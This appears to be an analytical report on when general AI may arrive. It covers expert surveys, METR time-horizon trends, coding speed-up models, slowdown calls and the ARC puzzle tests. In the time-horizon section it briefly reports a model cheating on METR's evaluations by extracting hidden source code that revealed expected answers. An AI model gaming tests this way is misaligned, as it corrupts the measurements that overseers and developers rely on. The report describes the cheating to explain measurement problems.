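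*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports forecasts for single occupations. In 2016 the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. They were much more cautious than the car industry, whose promises were for 2020 and 2021, but they still treated driving as one of the easier jobs, putting it 11 years away and HLMI 45 years away. The truck-driving forecast is for next year, and it sets a higher standard than a first driverless delivery because machines must be able to do the whole occupation better and more cheaply than people.

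### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so its medians can change even if nobody changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of its experts and of members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

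In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The event to forecast was more than half of LEAP's panelists agreeing that such a system existed.

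In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance is only 40% by 2050. It is likewise 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, but the unconditional date is clearly some years after 2050.

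LEAP's definition is far easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at one task in ten, and lets it cost more than the people it outperforms. LEAP's experts nevertheless gave a later date than 2042, which the researchers in AI Impacts' survey had given for HLMI more than a year earlier. Part of the reason may be that LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers, who tend to think about obstacles that AI researchers don't. LEAP's event may also take longer to happen, because a company has to sell the system and most of the panel has to accept that it qualifies. Who is asked and how the question is asked can affect a forecast more than a large difference in what is being forecast.

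The panel also forecast when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon on software at an 80% success rate, meaning that it succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, superforecasters by 2028, and the public by 2037. Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

The panel has also raised its forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute asked for ratings on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. That is well above the roughly 20% chance implied for AGI by 2039, so at least some of them must expect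 AI to transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

### Metaculus and a recent poll

The best-known AGI question on Metaculus is when someone will announce a single system that can pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The median forecast was about 2031 at the end of 2024. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends were in the 2030s.

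Metaculus forecasters expect general AI about a decade or two earlier than the expert panels do. They are volunteers, and many probably joined because they expect AI to advance quickly. They also use a narrower test for general AI. But they can revise a forecast the day after a new model appears, while the answers in the latest AI Impacts survey are two years old.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) on the Romanian site Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of those polled, 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19%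 in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. A sample this small is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but the result fits Aguilera Briones's finding that the answer depends on the definition.

### Who answers and what they know

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that 85% to 90% of the people invited don't reply. Those who do may be unusually excited or worried about AI. In AI Impacts' methods *FAQ*, Grace replies that these response rates are normal for surveys sent to so many people. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%.

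Grace also argues that people could not easily have chosen to take part because of their opinions. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Most of this defense concerns the survey's questions about human extinction, but it also applies to the forecast dates.

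AI Impacts found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Those who took part expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. This effect is much smaller than the effect of question wording.

A more serious gap is that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents staff at the companies that build the strongest models, as Portfolio notes. AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences where these companies publish less than they used to. Their staff have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and the heads of the leading laboratories expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert does. Their inside knowledge makes their forecasts worth collecting, but the car companies also had inside knowledge, and their dates for driverless cars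 were still inaccurate.

The strongest objection to the surveys is that the answers depend on how the questions are framed, and AI Impacts does not dispute the evidence for this. Changing the form of the question doubled the expected wait for HLMI, and asking about occupations roughly quadrupled it. The effect can be even larger for very unlikely events. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 750,000 times smaller when people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that has found such an extreme effect, and that AI Impacts asks its questions in several forms to reveal this sensitivity.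 Asking in several forms is good practice, but combining two inconsistent answers doesn't make the result accurate.

Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and that their answers differ so widely that most must be far from the truth. They point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be good. This works when people's errors are independent and cancel out, but the framing effects show that the way a question is asked can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction.

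Grace's best defense is that governments cannot avoid guessing when general AI will arrive. Any decision about whether to regulate AI already depends on such a guess, and the stated guesses of thousands of researchers are better than one official's unstated guess. She recommends treating the dates as rough estimates. LEAP partly tests whether poor forecasting skill distorts them, because it includes superforecasters, who forecast well but generally know less about AI. Their conditional median for AGI was only three years earlier than the experts', so a lack of forecasting skill does not seem to explain why the experts' dates are so late. Both groups could still be wrong for the same reasons, because they read much of the same evidence and answered the same question.

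## Forecasts of general AI from trends and models

Instead of surveying people about when general AI will arrive, forecasters can calculate a date from three numbers: how capable AI is now, how fast it is improving, and how capable it must become. Researchers can measure the first two at least roughly. The third is mostly a guess, so forecasters who agree on the other two can still predict dates that are years apart.

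Current forecasting models build on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra used the human brain and evolution as reference points to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford that much. The answer depended on the length of the tasks such an AI would have to handle. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has since based its best-known measurement on task length. Cotra now works at METR.

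### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can handle, measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest about 30 hours. Writing a script that converts a data file from one format to another, for example, takes about an hour. METR hired professionals with an average of five years' experience and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so one very slow attempt doesn't distort it much.

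AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each in METR's current procedure, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. This doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin flip. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

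Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% ones. Putting that ratio into the formula gives a *β* of about 0.86 and a 99% horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, or about 15 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and the curve is unreliable that far from the middle. Still, the gap between an AI that succeeds half the time and one that a company can leave unsupervised is as large as the gap was between a good demonstration of a driverless car and a robotaxi.

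### From a horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If it keeps doubling every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a target is

*d* × log₂(target / current horizon)

Going from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes about four and a half years, until the middle of 2029. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, Kwa and colleagues put the date between late 2028 and early 2031.

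The trend has been faster since then. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period but 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month would take 3.8 more doublings, so at the recent pace AI would get there in mid-2027, two years earlier than the original trend implied.

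That date is uncertain. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the low end gives a horizon of one working month in late 2027, and starting from the high end gives mid-2026. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

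Cheating by models has made time horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as successes or failures.

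*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. METR has added much longer tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

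### Which horizon would be enough

Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR times people who have never seen the project before. On real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore match less than two hours of an experienced employee's work. At 4.3 months per doubling, horizons would take 10 to 18 months to grow by a factor of 5 to 18.

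Guesses about the target differ by more than that, but the horizon grows by doubling, which reduces their effect on the forecast date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, used to think an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three working years. Early in 2026 he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the pace he assumes. If no finite horizon is enough, because some parts of a programmer's job aren't tasks of any length, the calculation gives no date.

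Figures from inside the companies suggest that AI agents do much worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This estimate is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, but it implies a doubling time of about five months, close to METR's trend. The October horizon is far shorter than the 12 hours METR had measured for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier.

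In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that the best-known forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The same crude fit supports this, since its 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably completing short ones. Naam's measure is more relevant if an automated coder has to be reliable.

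### The coding speed-up model

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found a way around the missing target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now give most weight to a different trend, the factor *u* by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. If *u* is 1, AI gives no help, so *u* − 1 is the extra speed that AI provides. Their simplest model assumes that this extra speed doubles every *d* months. If *u* is *u*₀ today and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of *U*, the wait is

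*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1), and a required speed-up of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The speed-up reaches 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20, and passes 20 in May 2028.

The other rows of the table change one estimate at a time and count from mid-August 2026.

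| Estimate changed | Speed-up now | Months per doubling | Speed-up needed | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| AI helps much less today | 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| AI hardly helps today | 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| AI helps as much as Anthropic's staff reported | 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| The extra speed doubles faster | 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
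| An automated coder needs a larger speed-up | 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Some evidence supports each present-day figure. The two lowest come from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster.

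Counting lines of code doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain. METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to calculate that researchers' total output would rise by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, if the new code were as good as the old and they had spent half their time coding. In a separate METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but no one has measured it.

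Even less evidence supports the doubling time, *d*. In Anthropic's surveys, the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Any error in *d* causes a proportional error in the wait.

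A smooth exponential trend in the speed-up could also stall near the end. Suppose AI does a share *f* of coding instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The speed-up is then 1 / (1 − *f*), so a speed-up of 2 means AI does half the work and 20 means it does 95%. Going from 2 to 20 therefore requires people's share to fall tenfold, from 50% to 5%. In Karpathy's terms that is one more nine, and 21 months happens to be about how long each nine took his team at Tesla. If the last tenth of coding is much harder than the rest, the speed-up will stall near 10 for a while, whatever the earlier trend.

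### From automated coding to general AI

The group's full model is based on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs and simulates when the leading company will have that much. AI that helps with research makes methods improve faster, so effective compute can grow faster before the automated coder arrives as well as after. This is one reason Kokotajlo's overall median is six months earlier than the simple model's date.

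Lifland and colleagues set the requirement in three ways, using time horizons, the coding speed-up and the revenue of the leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three give similar dates, which he takes as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because he chose the numbers for all three. The group concedes that its members may have unconsciously favored estimates that confirmed their existing views.

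The group's closest equivalent to general AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the group's forecasting model, getting there from an automated coder requires AI to become good at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Evidence on whether AI has this skill is mixed. In an unpublished test by the research organization P-Zero, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on problems with checkable answers, but METR's staff rejected every evaluation that AI models designed for them. Since August the forecasting model has also included the time needed to train a new AI after each improvement in methods, which makes a very sudden jump to general AI less likely.

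### How the group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts. When it released its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Lifland's median for a milestone slightly harder than the automated coder was 2030. By December, using a new model, he expected even the automated coder to arrive only in 2032. The dates then moved earlier in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this change mainly to horizons that were doubling faster than the group had assumed and to the success of coding agents.

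| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

After a year and a half of new evidence, Lifland has returned to about the year he started with. His 90% date is October 2070, compared with April 2030 for Kokotajlo, though the two work together and use the same model. Most of the difference comes from Lifland allowing more time for mistakes in the model and for a shortage of good training data, which the model assumes will improve in step with methods. Halstead, whose median is January 2029, also thought the model understated the uncertainty and cut its 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%.

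The group also grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In April it estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and in August at 70% to 90%. Dividing the scenario's timetable by the pace, the group calculates that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%.

A pace of 70% to 90% is impressive for a story that many readers took as science fiction, but the group graded its own forecast, and the figure depends on which measures it included and how it averaged them. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and gives them priority access to computing power by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the group can tell. The group also overestimated how much attention the public would give AI. The grade is therefore better evidence about technical progress than about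 the politics around it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, most evidence that AI speeds up AI research came from AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed assessment by outsiders. Over 11 weeks, METR examined training data, computing budgets and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

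The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). For example, if the pace doubled, it would have risen only about 20% without AI's help. People still lead the research and use AI mainly as an assistant.

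METR lists reasons to doubt the number, including that the index covers tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The larger problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said the details would show other developers how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is easier to do because METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

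Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If 12 were the true coding speed-up, Kokotajlo's simple model would put the automated coder four months away. The company's progress had roughly doubled, so either the staff were exaggerating or most of their extra output wasn't leading to better models. Both are probably true. Research is also held up while experiments run and people decide what to try next.

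How much a doubled pace should shorten a forecast wait depends on how much of the speedup the forecast already includes. A forecaster who used the old seven-month doubling time should shorten the wait a good deal. The August coding model already relies on surveys from the fast period, so halving its 21-month wait would count much of the same acceleration twice. METR's finding is better evidence for the group's quick doubling times than for even quicker ones. METR also saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times during the work.

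### What a trend assumes about research direction

All these calculations assume that present methods will keep improving until they are good enough, though the improvements can include new ideas. The horizon trend since 2019 already reflects several, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and has produced much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that useful ideas will keep coming about as often as before, and that no particular one is indispensable.

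The AI Futures Model makes this assumption by using effective compute, which counts a better method as more computing. In the model, enough computing and enough small improvements can therefore eventually reach any ability. If general AI needs something that current methods lack, such as a way to keep learning after training, more effective compute of the present kind won't provide it. The curves could then rise as forecast but level off just below the target, with no sign of this in their earlier shape.

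Extrapolating a trend can also underestimate progress, because a smooth curve doesn't account for a switch to a much better research direction. Wide forecasts such as Lifland's allow for both possibilities but don't give the probability of each. Trends therefore can't show whether research direction matters, but they do show how quickly the current direction is advancing, which anyone proposing another direction needs to know.

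### Deliberate slowdowns

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, an assumption that matters more now than it would have a year ago. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division backed him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found that the company's progress was still accelerating in October, so the call had no visible effect in its first weeks.

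An effective slowdown could move the dates more than most disputes about the models do. If companies halved their pace six months into the 21 months Kokotajlo forecasts, the remaining 15 months of progress would take 30, and the automated coder would arrive in August 2029 instead of May 2028.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a long pause that prevents the automated coder from arriving for decades. The forecasters' original curves then apply with only 60% probability, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the original curve reaches 83%. Kokotajlo's curve reaches 83% before April 2030, so his median moves by less than two and a half years. Lifland's curve passes 50% in 2030 but 90% only in 2070, so his median could move by decades. The 40% is invented, but the calculation shows that assuming no long pause can greatly change a forecaster's median if the curve is wide.

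Slowdowns are also more likely when progress is fast, because fast progress alarms governments and companies. If progress is slow for technical reasons, hardly anyone will try to restrain it. A slowdown is therefore most likely to push back the early dates in a forecast. Multiplying the whole curve by the chance of no slowdown, as in the example above, does not account for this.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on what it limits. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI proposed in November that pacing be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity tracks the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone might delay the automated coder less than it appears to. A limit on computing would be easier to translate into a date, and the AI Futures Model can now simulate such a limit.

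No binding slowdown exists yet. A joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Anyone using the group's dates to plan has to add their own estimate of whether governments and companies will overcome that pressure, because the models don't provide one.

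## Who says general AI needs a different research direction, and why

Some well-known researchers reject the assumption behind trend forecasts, that present methods will keep improving until they are good enough. They think current methods lack a particular ability that more computing won't supply, and that the field would reach general AI sooner by working on something else. For about forty years, people have said this about whichever methods were popular, so we can compare the older claims with what happened.

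### McCarthy, Minsky and the wait for new ideas

John McCarthy, who organized the 1956 conference that founded and named the field of AI, said in the interview *AI: The Second Wave* (1987) that human-level programs were "between 5 and 500 years" away. He thought AI had conceptual problems that nobody had formulated, and noted that it took 100 years to get from Mendel to the genetic code. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) gave the same range and argued that "more of the same" would not be enough, even with computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts and bigger neural networks. He wrote that the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas.

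McCarthy's range of 1992 to 2487 is so wide that it is almost impossible to get wrong. He meant that the date depends on discoveries whose timing nobody can predict. His "no" to bigger neural networks is easier to judge. Today's AI did need new ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind language models, but enlarging the networks achieved far more than his answer suggested.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the field had wasted time. In a 2010 interview, NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he recalled that the founders had expected machines about as smart as a person in 30 or 40 years, and he still thought "that could have happened". He blamed the loss of long-term funding and academic jobs after the 1970s, and also his colleagues, who each hoped that one method, such as statistics, simulated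 evolution or logic, would solve everything. Minsky wanted 20 or 30 methods and a higher-level program to choose between them.

Minsky had made a similar complaint in 1993 to the science writer John Horgan, who recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (2026) that Minsky blamed an "investment principle", by which people keep doing what they already do well. When Minsky won an award in 2014, he said the wait for machines as smart as humans depended on how many people were "working on the right problems" (BBVA Foundation, *Marvin Minsky, founding father of artificial intelligence*, 2014). He added that both researchers and money were scarce, so his claim was about the amount of effort as well as its direction.

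Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, said in MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) that the field went wrong in the 1980s by splitting into specialties such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. He argued that researchers then worked on the problems their own methods could handle and neglected the fundamental ones.

A year later a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field moved quickly toward one of the specialties Winston had complained about. Minsky's favorite example of the common sense machines lacked was that you can pull something with a string but can't push it. Language models now explain this easily, without anyone having first built his 20 or 30 methods. These events support the two men's belief that a change of direction could speed up progress, but the change that worked was not the one they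 wanted. Critics of today's methods could also be right that the field is on a slow path and still choose a slower one.

### Chollet's claim that OpenAI cost the field years

François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, said in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He was working at Google when he told Patel this in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. He said OpenAI had stopped publishing how its best models worked, and other companies followed. He also said its success had drawn nearly everyone to language models. Language models and similar systems received almost half of AI funding in 2023, according to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. Chollet thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousandth as many researchers, because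 they explored more directions.

Chollet's argument depends on a distinction between skill and intelligence. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of small programs for solving familiar tasks and retrieves one that fits. He said the models of 2024 could decode a cipher that shifts each letter by three or five places, which is common on the internet, but failed when the shift was nine. A system that had worked out the rule could handle any shift. He argued that more training would give a model more skills without making it better at truly new tasks.

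Chollet's preferred method combines neural networks with program search, in which a computer tries combinations of basic operations until one reproduces the examples it was given. Program search can learn a rule from one or two examples, while a neural network needs many. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with program length. With 100 basic operations and programs ten steps long, there are 100¹⁰ possibilities, or a hundred billion billion. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible choices, only 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, would remain. Chollet left Google and co-founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to pursue this combination.

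No measurement supports his figure of 5 to 10 years, and his claim about secrecy looks weak. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results, so in this case secrecy delayed others by about four months. The effect of concentrating on language models is harder to judge. Some of the money spent on them would otherwise have gone to other AI research, but much of it probably wouldn't have gone to AI at all.

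Chollet's claim that OpenAI set the field back 5 to 10 years also fits poorly with his own forecast. Summify, a site that summarizes interviews, reports that by March 2026 he expected AGI by 2030. If both were right, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without the delay. That is hard to believe, because the best entries in his early competitions solved only about 20% of puzzles that he considers easy for a child. The claim is better read as a complaint about priorities than as an estimate.

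### The ARC puzzles and o3

Those puzzles make up the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019. Each shows a few pairs of small colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Willison, a software developer who collects Chollet's remarks on his blog, describes one where the solver draws a line between blue squares and turns every rectangle it crosses blue. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers shouldn't help.

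Chollet reported that ordinary people scored about 85% on the test puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. When Chollet spoke to Patel, the best result was about 35%, from a small language model that Jack Cole had trained on millions of artificial puzzles. Cole's system also retrained itself briefly on the examples in each test puzzle. Without that step, Chollet said, such a model would score 1% or 2%. He concluded that an intelligent system has to adapt while it works on a problem, which researchers call test-time adaptation.

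In the interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Patel described friends who expected AGI soon but agreed with Chollet that size alone was not enough. They thought companies would also reward models for reasoning that led to correct answers, and that adding this would be fairly simple, but Chollet thought it was the hard part.

Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, as Chollet reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He called the result a surprising and important jump. The cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Willison estimated that the other would have cost about $1.15 million, or nearly $2,900 per puzzle.

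Chollet was clearly wrong about how soon a language model could do this. He had also told Patel that a score of 80% would "quite possibly" mean AI was on track for AGI, provided the model hadn't trained on material that anticipated the test. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so o3 didn't fully meet his condition, although Cole's model had trained on millions of puzzles and scored much lower. In January 2025 Chollet wrote that passing the test proved some fluid intelligence but showed "rather little" about how close a system was to a human. He may be right, but he had given the test more weight before o3 passed it.

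Chollet suggested that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a neural network, which would be program search in ordinary language. He admitted he was guessing. DeepSeek's results suggest a simpler explanation. Its model learned to write long chains of reasoning, check them and try again because the company rewarded correct answers. DeepSeek also tried a separate tree search but couldn't get it to work well at scale.

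Chollet was right that a model that answers at once, without working through the problem, was not enough. But the missing part was an addition to language models, as Patel's friends had predicted, and it came from a company that Chollet accused of holding the field back. General AI may need new ideas but not a new research direction, because the field can add ideas to the methods it already spends most of its money on. In 2025, after o3, Chollet said his expected wait for AGI had fallen from about ten years to five.

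### The later ARC tests

Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 requires the solver to combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

| Test | Released | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024 | 87.5% in December 2024, 97.5% in July 2026 |
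| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 1% to 2% for o3 | 90.4% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% in September 2026, 100% in December with a special setup |

The first test took about five years to beat, the second about 16 months, and the third about nine months. People who think a new direction is necessary have to explain why each test designed to expose the weakness of current methods was beaten sooner than the last.

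ARC-AGI-3 is also a demanding test of efficiency. The score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. The human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of an AI that scores 1% because it takes 100 actions where a person takes 10. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September score of 62.7%. If the model was equally efficient on every level, it took about 26% more actions than the human standard.

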